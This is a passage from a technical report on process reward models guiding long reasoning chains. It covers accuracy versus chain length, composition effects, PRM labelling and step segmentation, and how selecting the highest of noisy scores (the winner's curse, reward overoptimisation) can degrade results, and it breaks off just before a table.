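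Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, sampled five solutions to each question and sorted them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less and sometimes fell with length, especially on harder benchmarks. Correct solutions were also shorter on average than wrong ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which also adjusts for the typical length on each question, finds the effect mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time. Accuracy on these questions peaks when solutions are about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter.

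Even this does not show that the extra length did the harm, because a chain that gets stuck has no answer and so continues. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by making models continue after they had finished, using 90 problems from AIME. They removed the final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model go on. They repeated this 40 times.

Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1-Distill. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and for LIMO, another open model, accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated. Size alone does not explain the difference, because QwQ also has 32 billion parameters.

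Revision changed fewer than 10% of answers from wrong to right for every model, and the two models that declined changed right answers to wrong more often than the reverse. When the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer in 72% of revisions. The better models improved mainly by revising short solutions, and successful revisions levelled off after about ten rounds.

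This experiment used no PRM and put every solution through the same 40 rounds, so the decline came from the language models themselves. But it happened after they would normally have stopped, so it is weaker evidence about step 200 of a chain that naturally runs to 400 steps.

Researchers still disagree about why a model would get worse as it writes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the decline to the limited capacity of the model's attention mechanism, and contrasts this with an account in which errors accumulate step by step. Accumulation alone could have a large effect. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never repaired, only 37% of chains would be free of such errors after 100 steps.

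Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a model keeps reasoning normally after reaching a correct answer. They interrupted the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill every 512 tokens on MATH problems and made it answer. If a chain gave a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens, they sampled four new continuations from the first point where it did. Across 379 such points, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of these points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

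Losses are larger in other settings. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that further reasoning can invalidate a correct answer, with error rates as high as 20.59%. Often, though, continuing only wastes effort. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) found that models working on mathematics typically settle on their final answer after about 60% of the steps. The remaining 40% would score poorly on any measure of progress, whether or not they risked making the answer wrong.

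### The first step has a large influence

A decline from the start would make sense if the first step largely determined the outcome and left later steps little to add. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the first step's influence using the seven-billion-parameter R1-Distill on 38 AIME problems that the model sometimes solved. They sampled 64 chains per problem, cut each one after the first step and made the model answer immediately. The full chain ended correctly 79.7% of the time when this early answer was right and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong.

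Easier problems will have both better first steps and better final answers, which could produce such a gap by itself. Liao and colleagues therefore grouped the problems by how often the model solved them, and the gap remained:

| How often the model solves the problem | Final accuracy after a right early answer | After a wrong early answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% |
| 33% to 67% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
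| Above 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% |

Their steps are longer than the paragraphs that a PRM usually scores. A new step begins where a keyword signals a switch in the reasoning, so the first step may contain a whole attempt at the problem. It's less surprising for a whole attempt to predict the outcome than for one opening paragraph to do so.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues changed the opening directly. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that openly gave the answer, and started a new chain with the rest. In one version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The seven-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the unaltered opening and 28.5% with the altered one. Larger models recovered more often. Accuracy fell from 100% to 85.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version and to 78.7% for Qwen3-235B.

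Zhou and colleagues found that planting an error in the middle of a chain reduced accuracy much less than altering the opening did. At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill already had the right answer, they inserted a remark that it had made a mistake, followed by a wrong answer. When forced to answer at once, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the remark. In the experiment with altered openings, the same model's accuracy had fallen from 95.4% to 64.4%.

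Correct work earlier in the chain probably helps a model recover from an error, and a chain that opens with an error has no such work. The two experiments also used different problems and different kinds of error, so they don't isolate the effect of position. Still, they suggest that early selections in a search need special care, which is difficult because a PRM has the least text to score at that stage.

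Liao and colleagues also compared the wording of each step with that of the conclusion, using five model families. Similarity was highest for the first step, dropped sharply and then levelled off. This measures only resemblance, so it doesn't show that step quality falls from the start. A step that tests a doubtful case may be useful even if its wording is very different from the conclusion's.

### A falling average when no chain gets worse

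Chains finish at different times, and those still running late on are mostly hard or failing ones. An average over the running chains can therefore fall even if every chain is improving. Take ten chains, with quality measured as the chance that the model would be right if it had to answer now:

| Chains | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five on easy problems | 0.80 | 0.90 | Finished | Finished |
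| Three on medium problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Finished |
| Two on hard problems | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average of those still running | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The average rises by 0.09, then falls by 0.14 and by 0.19. This curve has the same concave, single-peaked shape that Zhang, Gao and colleagues report, although no individual chain gets worse. Stopping all the chains at step 20, where the average peaks, would lower the quality of every chain still running.

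Zhou and colleagues give an exact way to split such a change in two. Let *M*(*t*) be the average at step *t* over the chains still running then. For a later step *u*, let *S*(*t*) and *S*(*u*) be the averages at the two steps over only those chains that are still running at *u*. Since *S*(*u*) is the same as *M*(*u*),

*M*(*u*) − *M*(*t*) = [*S*(*u*) − *S*(*t*)] + [*S*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)].

The first bracket is the change within the same chains, and the second is the composition effect, the change due to other chains dropping out. Between steps 20 and 30 in the example, the five remaining chains improve from 0.46 to 0.54, a gain of 0.08. But at step 20 they were 0.22 below the average of all ten, so the overall average falls by 0.14.

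They applied this to six reasoning models on the harder problems in MATH-500, asking for an answer every 512 tokens. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens except in the last row:

| Model | Average of running chains | Change within the same chains | Composition effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
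| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the chains that were still running had improved, and wherever the average fell, it fell because the mix of chains changed. The last row is the closest to the long chains this report is about, but it is also the least certain. Its 95% interval for the change within chains runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so some decline is possible. All the models are small, and the measure is the accuracy of the answer given when a chain is interrupted, which may not match the quality of individual steps.

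These chains had no PRM, but the same effect can occur in a beam search if the average leaves out finished solutions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues do not say in their abstract how they handled finished solutions, so the effect may or may not contribute to the curve they report.

### Telling the causes apart

A decline could come from the language model writing worse steps, from the PRM selecting worse prefixes, or from the composition effect. To separate these causes, an experimenter could run the search twice on the same problems, with the same beam width and number of extensions, keeping the prefixes with the highest PRM scores in one run and random prefixes in the other. At fixed positions, the experimenter would interrupt every prefix, ask for an answer and record the accuracy. Finished solutions would keep their final answers.

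Suppose accuracy starts at 0.60 in both runs and these are the averages 100 steps later:

| Run and average | Accuracy | Difference from the line above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.60 | |
| Random selection, all solutions | 0.57 | −0.03, from the language model |
| PRM selection, all solutions | 0.52 | −0.05, from selection |
| PRM selection, unfinished solutions only | 0.40 | −0.12, from composition |

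A plot of only the unfinished solutions in the PRM-guided run would show a fall of 0.20. Selection accounts for a quarter of that fall, so the PRM is not responsible for all of it.

Measuring success probability as well would give a stricter test of selection, since random selection should leave it level, but it would take far more compute. Following a single prefix at each of 20 positions on 100 problems, with 128 completions per prefix and 10,000 tokens per completion, would take about 2.6 billion tokens. This is feasible, as Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty generated more than ten times as many tokens to compare search strategies.

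The random-selection test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues comes close to this design, but it compared only final accuracy, so it does not show where in the chain their value model helped or whether the benefit shrank later.

A further run could select candidates by measured success probability instead of a PRM score, to find out how good the available candidates were. Bachmann and colleagues did something similar, sampling several possible next chunks of reasoning, estimating the success probability after each and keeping the best. On the two AIME 2025 problems for which they plot the results, success probability rose almost steadily, while in ordinary chains it stayed flat for long stretches or fell. On those problems at least, the language model could write good continuations throughout, and a search needed a score that could identify them.

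## How well can a PRM judge a long, self-correcting solution?

PRM scores near the end of a solution predict moderately well whether the answer will be right, and earlier scores predict it less well. Most PRMs were trained on short solutions with labels that stopped at the first mistake, so their training data included few labeled steps that correct a mistake. PRMs trained on labels designed for long chains are better at choosing among finished solutions, but they have improved guided search much less.

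### The earliest scores are the least informative

Cinquin and colleagues correlated the PRM's score at each step with whether the final answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If half the solutions were right and the scores followed bell curves, the PRM would score a random right solution above a random wrong one about 79% of the time near the end and about 71% of the time ten steps earlier.

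They measured depth as distance back from the end of the solution, so their statement that reliability "degrades with reasoning depth" means that the scores are least informative early in the chain. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which applies PRM-guided search to problems with images, likewise reports that the PRM's training loss was high at early steps.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because the outcome of a solution is still uncertain in its early steps. Suppose half of all prefixes at an early step have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. A scorer that gave these exact chances would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the final outcomes. By the end of the solution the outcome is settled, so the same scorer would have a correlation of 1. The early figure of 0.37 may therefore be close to the best possible, but the later figure of 0.5 shows a clear failing in the PRM,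 which has the whole solution as input by then.

PRMs may still be missing useful early information because they read only the solution's text. According to *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), the language model's internal activations at early steps are enough to distinguish promising solutions from unpromising ones.

The correlations also pool solutions to different problems. Part of a PRM's correlation can come from scoring solutions to easy problems higher, but that doesn't help a search, which compares attempts at the same problem. The scores may therefore be less informative for ranking candidates than these figures suggest.

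The PRM was trained on GSM8K and MATH, and its scores were generally less informative on other problem sets. Counting back from the last step, this gap persisted until about 30 steps before the end, where the correlations for familiar and unfamiliar sets were similarly low. Solutions averaged only 9.7 steps, so the correlations that far back come from a few unusually long ones. Familiarity does not explain all the variation. At the last step, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K, but 0.70 on SVAMP, an unfamiliar set of elementary word problems. It was only 0.31 on AQuA, a multiple-choice set, perhaps because a flawed solution can still reach the right option.

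### Early scores and late steps

Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that step quality falls late in a long chain, or throughout it. This is compatible with Cinquin and colleagues' finding, which is about how well the scores predict the outcome rather than how good the steps are, but neither result explains the other. If uninformative scores caused the decline, most of the damage should occur early, and selection should improve closer to the answer.

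The two results also count position from opposite ends of the solution. Ten steps before the end is roughly the beginning of a typical solution in the study by Cinquin and colleagues, but it is step 390 of a 400-step chain. The results could still be indirectly connected, since a poor early choice could commit the search to an approach whose problems appear only later, but neither study tests this.

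A scorer's bias could also look like a decline in step quality. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had the language model GPT-5-mini grade nearly 600,000 steps from PRM800K. It accepted 83.1% of them, while human labelers accepted 91.3%, and it was harsher on later steps (the correlation between position and error was −0.22). GPT-5-mini is not a trained PRM, so the size of this bias may not carry over to PRMs. Such a bias would do little harm in beam search, which compares candidates at the same position, but it would mislead anyone who plotted scores against position and took them for step quality.

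### Labels that stop at the first mistake

Zhang and colleagues trained their early PRMs on solutions from which they had deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong, because they considered the correctness of later steps irrelevant. This is reasonable for short solutions, where later steps usually build on the mistake. But right and wrong steps often alternate in long chains, and this training data contains no examples of a right step that follows a wrong one.

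Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model made mistakes and corrected them. They then measured how often three existing PRMs accepted the solutions:

| PRM | No mistakes | Corrected mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork PRM | 93% | 59% |
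| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

Since every solution was correct, a PRM that accepted everything would score 100% on both sets. The Qwen PRM may therefore have done well partly because it is lenient. In a separate test on individual steps, it accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. Math-Shepherd's PRM was too strict and accepted only 38% of the correct steps.

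Yang and colleagues proposed two rules for labelling steps after a mistake. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying something new. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. For the problem of adding the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, the labels might look like this:

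| Step | Labels up to the first error | Propagation and cessation | Hard completion label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 481 is prime | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| So the answer is 3 + 481 = 484 | None | Wrong | 1 |
| Wait, 481 = 13 × 37 | None | Right | 1 |
| So the answer is 3 + 37 = 40 | None | Right | 1 |

The last column assumes that at least one completion from each step reaches 40. If so, the mistake and its correction get the same hard completion label.

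A reasoning model applied the two rules. Human checkers judged 96% of the annotations by OpenAI's o1 accurate, compared with 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67% for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues used the method to produce 1.7 million samples, then trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM on them.

They tested it in a guided search that sampled eight candidates for each step and kept one, and in best-of-64. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long chains wrote the solutions:

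| PRM | Search, MATH-500 | Search, AIME 2024 | Best-of-64, MATH-500 | Best-of-64, AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 75.0% | 16.7% | 81.6% | 26.7% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 73.8% | 13.3% | 77.6% | 16.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 70.2% | 10.0% | 77.8% | 26.7% |

Guided search with the new PRM solved five more of the 500 MATH-500 problems than guided search with the next best PRM, a lead of 1 percentage point, and one more of the 30 AIME problems. The new PRM's lead in best-of-64 on MATH-500 was much larger, at 3.8 percentage points.

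Best-of-64 generates about eight times as much text as this search, so best-of-8 is the fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues report best-of-8 only for a version of their PRM trained on part of the data. Even so, best-of-8 with that version reached 78.6% on MATH-500, 3.6 points above guided search with the full PRM, and matched its 16.7% on AIME. Choosing among finished solutions worked at least as well as choosing at every step, even with a PRM built for long chains.

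It is also unclear how much the labels after the first error helped. Yang and colleagues retrained the PRM on the same solutions with labels only up to the first error, and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. Accuracy returned to 79.2% when they added enough solutions to equalise the number of labelled steps, so the main benefit on that benchmark seems to be getting more labels from each solution. On AIME the original PRM still led, 23.3% to 16.7%, but that difference is only two problems.

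A test on another model's solutions supports the PRM as a whole more strongly. For each AIME 2024 problem, Yang and colleagues took ten solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill, at most two of which were correct. Their PRM picked a correct solution on at least 50% of the problems, and the Qwen PRM did so on at most 37%. Picking at random would have averaged at most 20%.

### Noisy labels

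Besides being unreliable, completion labels for long chains take a lot of compute to produce. Yang and colleagues used some 23,000 GPU hours to label about a million steps this way. Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of labels by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each. They tested the resulting PRMs on best-of-8 and on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

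| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Human labels were best for finding mistakes despite being the fewest, while completion labels were best for choosing final answers, though only by a point. One reason is that best-of-8 counts a correct final answer as a success even when the reasoning is flawed, so a PRM can score lower for marking down a flawed solution. None of the three beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

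Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the completions and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, yet a PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter for the PRM they released, which scored 73.5 on that benchmark. It was still weak on solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which are common in long chains. It identified the mistake in 54% of these cases, compared with 14% for Math-Shepherd's PRM.

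Discounting completions that succeed only by correcting an earlier mistake also helps. When Xie and colleagues did this, their PRM's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3. It rose to 57.4 when they also replaced labels that were far from the PRM's own scores with those scores. Best-of-8 accuracy went from 71.5% to 75.9%, but majority voting scored 75.8%, so a PRM can become much better at finding mistakes and still barely beat majority voting.

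The remaining errors lean toward accepting wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because right steps outnumber wrong ones in the training data. Of the PRM800K steps that Murugaboopathy and colleagues used, 91.3% were right, so a scorer that accepted every step would be 91.3% accurate without catching any mistakes.

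### Can existing PRMs score thinking traces?

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long, loosely organised thinking trace and then a short, tidy response. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PRMs trained on tidy solutions could also judge the traces. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored R1's and a Gemini model's solutions to 1,000 problems. The two models' scores were fairly distinct on the responses but overlapped heavily on the traces. This overlap is weak evidence that the PRM misjudges traces, because the two models' traces may have been of similar quality.

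A second test measured whether high-scoring traces were useful for training. Each of four PRMs ranked 59,000 Gemini solutions, including their thinking traces. Zou and colleagues then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the top 1,000 from each ranking. The table gives that model's accuracy, with GPQA-Diamond being a set of advanced science questions:

| How the 1,000 solutions were chosen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
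| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 16.7% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 13.3% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork PRM | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion | 33.3% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion, scoring responses only | 36.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| By people | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7 billion | 40.0% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

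Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs are not ready to score thinking traces. Their conclusion fits Math-Shepherd's PRM, which did no better than random selection, but the Qwen PRMs did clearly better than random on MATH-500. Scoring only the responses, without the traces, improved the larger Qwen PRM's results by four problems on MATH-500 and three on GPQA-Diamond. The traces may be harder to score, but these differences are too small to show that the traces are the main obstacle.

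Zou and colleagues trained ReasonFlux-PRM on reasoning traces and final responses together, and it selected better training data than people did. Its training reward for each step combines the step's similarity to the final response, GPT-4o's assessment of its logic, and its coherence with the previous step. For a separate reward covering the whole solution, GPT-4o extracts the general strategy and a second model tries to solve the problem by following it.

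This design is poorly suited to guided search. The similarity score and GPT-4o's assessment both depend on the final response, which does not exist yet when a search chooses a step. Rewarding similarity may also penalise a useful check that rules out a wrong approach. Zou and colleagues tested their PRM in data selection, reinforcement learning and best-of-N, but not in beam search.

### What counts as a step?

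Long chains have no obvious unit to score. A paragraph may contain a full derivation or only the word "Wait". Yang and colleagues judged that splitting at blank lines broke up connected ideas and produced too many steps, so they had language models redraw the boundaries around complete pieces of reasoning. Their AIME solutions then averaged about 26 steps of 500 tokens each, much shorter than the 4,096-token blocks that worked best in value-guided search. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also divides chains by token count, rather than by sentence endings or words such as "however".

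Step boundaries may not matter much when a PRM chooses among finished solutions. In the R1-Distill test, Yang and colleagues' PRM chose correctly on 53.3% of problems when steps were split at words of reflection and on 50.0% when they were split at blank lines, a difference of one problem. Boundaries may matter more in a search, where the candidates in one pool can have very different lengths. A long calculation may make more progress than a short remark, but it also has more places for an error.

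Some scores also favour longer steps. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, replaced the PRM with an ordinary large language model and scored text by the probability that model assigned to it. They averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens to adjust for length, but longer steps still scored higher, probably because the beginning of a step is harder to predict than the rest. If the first token has a log-probability of −3 and every later one −0.2, a 10-token step averages −0.48 and a 50-token step −0.26, even if the reasoning is equally good.

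To fix this, they gave every candidate the same number of tokens, usually 20 or 50. The search kept the candidate that the large model scored highest relative to the small model writing the solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter writer and 32 candidates at a time, it scored 69.6% on MATH, against 69.8% for search with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science problems, it scored 39.0% against 32.4%. The two searches differed in scorer as well as step length, so these results do not show how much the fixed length contributed. The solutions were also short, averaging fewer than 1,000 tokens even on AIME.

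*CoLD* (2025) reports that step length also directly influences the scores of trained PRMs. Whether fixed-length chunks would help these PRMs depends on their training labels. A chunk that ends halfway through an equation may contain no complete claim to call right or wrong, which is a problem for a PRM trained on correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has a PRM estimate success probability, which is defined for any prefix. Even then, chunks of equal length can represent different amounts of progress, since one 50-token chunk may finish a calculation that another has only begun.

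## Why can choosing the highest score select worse steps?

The highest of many imperfect scores usually overestimates the step's quality, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates. However, the highest-scoring step is worse than a random one only when the PRM's errors favour wrong steps, for instance because its scores for wrong steps vary more or because it overrates a common mistake. In a long chain, small risks of choosing a wrong step at each selection also add up. Experiments on whole responses have found that true reward rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, but this is different from step quality rising and falling along the chain.

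### The winner's curse

Suppose a search has six equally good candidate steps, and the PRM's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the six is on average 0.13 too high, because the search picks the candidate whose error raises its score most. With 64 candidates, the highest score is on average 0.23 too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

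The search loses nothing here, because the candidates are equally good. When they differ, a high score is partly quality and partly luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for a simple case in which quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. If a candidate scores *x* above average, its quality is above average by an expected

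*x* · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If quality and error vary equally, half of any extra score reflects quality and half reflects error, so both the expected quality and the overestimate grow with the score. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions, choosing higher scores can never lower the true reward.

### More candidates, then worse results

In their experiments, however, the true reward did fall. They had to compute it many thousands of times, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran best-of-*n* with the small models and scored the winners with the large one.

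The results fitted a simple law:

true reward = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

The logarithm is natural, and the true reward starts at zero for a single sample. The quantity *d* measures how far selection shifts the output from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the initial rate of gain, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as *d* grows. The true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance.

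With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the law gives:

| Number of samples | *d* | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because *d* grows slowly with the number of samples. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.125 would move the peak from 147 samples to about 24 million, so a moderately better reward model could move the decline beyond the number of samples a search can practically draw.

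Gao and colleagues chose this law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to test how much the data matter. A 70-billion-parameter model provided the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest true reward. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

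They also prove that the gain has an upper limit, which depends on the amount of data and the strength of selection. Once the data become the bottleneck, stronger selection cannot raise the limit. The proof explains why the gains stop, but it does not show that they must reverse.

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as the number of samples grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. More complicated patterns are possible if the true reward goes up and down repeatedly as the score increases. In one test, they made the score and the true reward agree except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward of best-of-*n* rose and then fell.

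Scoring errors confined to the highest scores can do a lot of damage because selection repeatedly picks from that range. With 50 samples, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 5% of the score distribution 92% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports a rise and fall for standard best-of-*n*.

All of these experiments chose once, among finished responses. Gao and colleagues name beam search as a method that they had yet to explore.

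### How large a pool is too large?

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) applies the winner's curse to a single selection in a beam search. It assumes the pool contains one right candidate and *n* − 1 wrong ones, and that the right candidate is better by Δ. It also assumes every score has an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ.

The right candidate gets only one draw of the error, so its score is correct on average. The wrong candidates get *n* − 1 draws, and the best of them benefits from the luckiest. For a large pool, this bonus averages about σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)). The bonus cancels the right candidate's advantage when

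σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)) = Δ.

Solving for *n* gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool:

*n* = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The size of this pool depends heavily on the quality of the scorer:

| Δ/σ | Maximum useful pool | Right candidate scores highest in such a pool | Random pick is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1.1% |

The two percentage columns cover pools of 2, 8 and 91 candidates. They show that the scores are still useful at the formula's limit, where the highest score identifies the right candidate about 70% of the time, far more often than a random pick would.

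The limit is also too low even under its own assumptions, because the square root overstates the bonus in small pools. With the exact average of the best wrong score, the limits would be about 4, 28 and more than 400.

Dalal and colleagues give two other reasons for calling their limit conservative. A real pool may contain several right candidates. A beam search also keeps several prefixes, so it loses the right prefix only if enough wrong ones outscore it.

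### Two scorers, four widths

The test of this idea used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark covering ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three language models wrote the solutions. A search of width *k* drew *k* extensions from each prefix, so a width of 4 gave a pool of 16 extensions. With a width of 1, the search took whatever the model wrote.

One scorer was the PRM from Math-Shepherd. The other was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Each model scored its own solutions this way, and the search preferred the least surprising ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that each search answered correctly:

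| Language model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

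With the PRM, a width of 4 gained 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over a single sample. With perplexity, Qwen gained nothing and the other two models lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. Those losses are uncertain because they are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their combined standard errors.

These results show that the scorer matters, but they do not test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that perplexity supports a width of only 1 and that the PRM supports a width of at least 4. They tried no width above 4 because a single run on one subject took about a week on one GPU. Up to that width, the experiment did not find a decline under a PRM, since Mistral's dip at width 3 is smaller than its standard error.

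The baseline is also a single sample, which takes far less compute than a search that generates 16 candidates per step. The comparison does not show whether using the same PRM to choose among finished solutions would have gained as much.

On high-school biology, Mistral scored 59.7% with perplexity-guided search at a width of 4 and 63.0% with single samples. Dalal and colleagues found 25 questions that the single sample got right and the search got wrong, and the search's wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the correct ones. This is weak evidence of a harmful bias, because a search for better scores will usually beat a single sample's score, whether its answer is right or wrong.

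In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1, which suggests that the scorer could barely tell the candidates apart. Anyone running a search can check these margins without knowing the right answers.

### What makes the choice worse than random?

Suppose a pool of 16 has one right candidate and the scorer's noise equals the quality gap (Δ = σ). Although this pool is six times the maximum useful size, the right candidate still has the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random pick. If the search keeps four candidates, it keeps the right one about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for four random picks.

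For any Δ above zero, the right candidate is more likely to rank first than any particular wrong one, as long as all the errors follow the same bell curve. If perplexity did lower accuracy for Llama and Mistral, the winner's curse alone cannot explain it, and perplexity must have favoured wrong steps.

Assuming that only one candidate is ever right also makes large pools look worse than they are, because every added candidate is then wrong. In a real search, the language model writes the added candidates too, and some of them will be right. If one in every 16 candidates is right, the highest-scoring candidate is right 26% of the time in a pool of 16, 36% in a pool of 64 and 47% in a pool of 256.

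Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that as the pool grows, the accuracy of choosing the highest score approaches the share of right candidates among those with the very highest scores. Under the assumptions above, this share approaches 100%. In practice, it depends on the scorer. If 60% of the steps that a PRM scores at the very top are right, choosing the highest score from a huge pool will give a right step 60% of the time. That is better than choosing at random if 30% of all steps are right, but worse if 80% are.

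#### Scores that vary more for wrong steps

A PRM may catch some mistakes and miss others, so that wrong steps receive both very low and very high scores. Suppose half of all candidates are right, and right steps score better on average by Δ. Their errors have a standard deviation of Δ as well. The table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate is right if the errors on wrong steps are equally large, and if they are twice as large:

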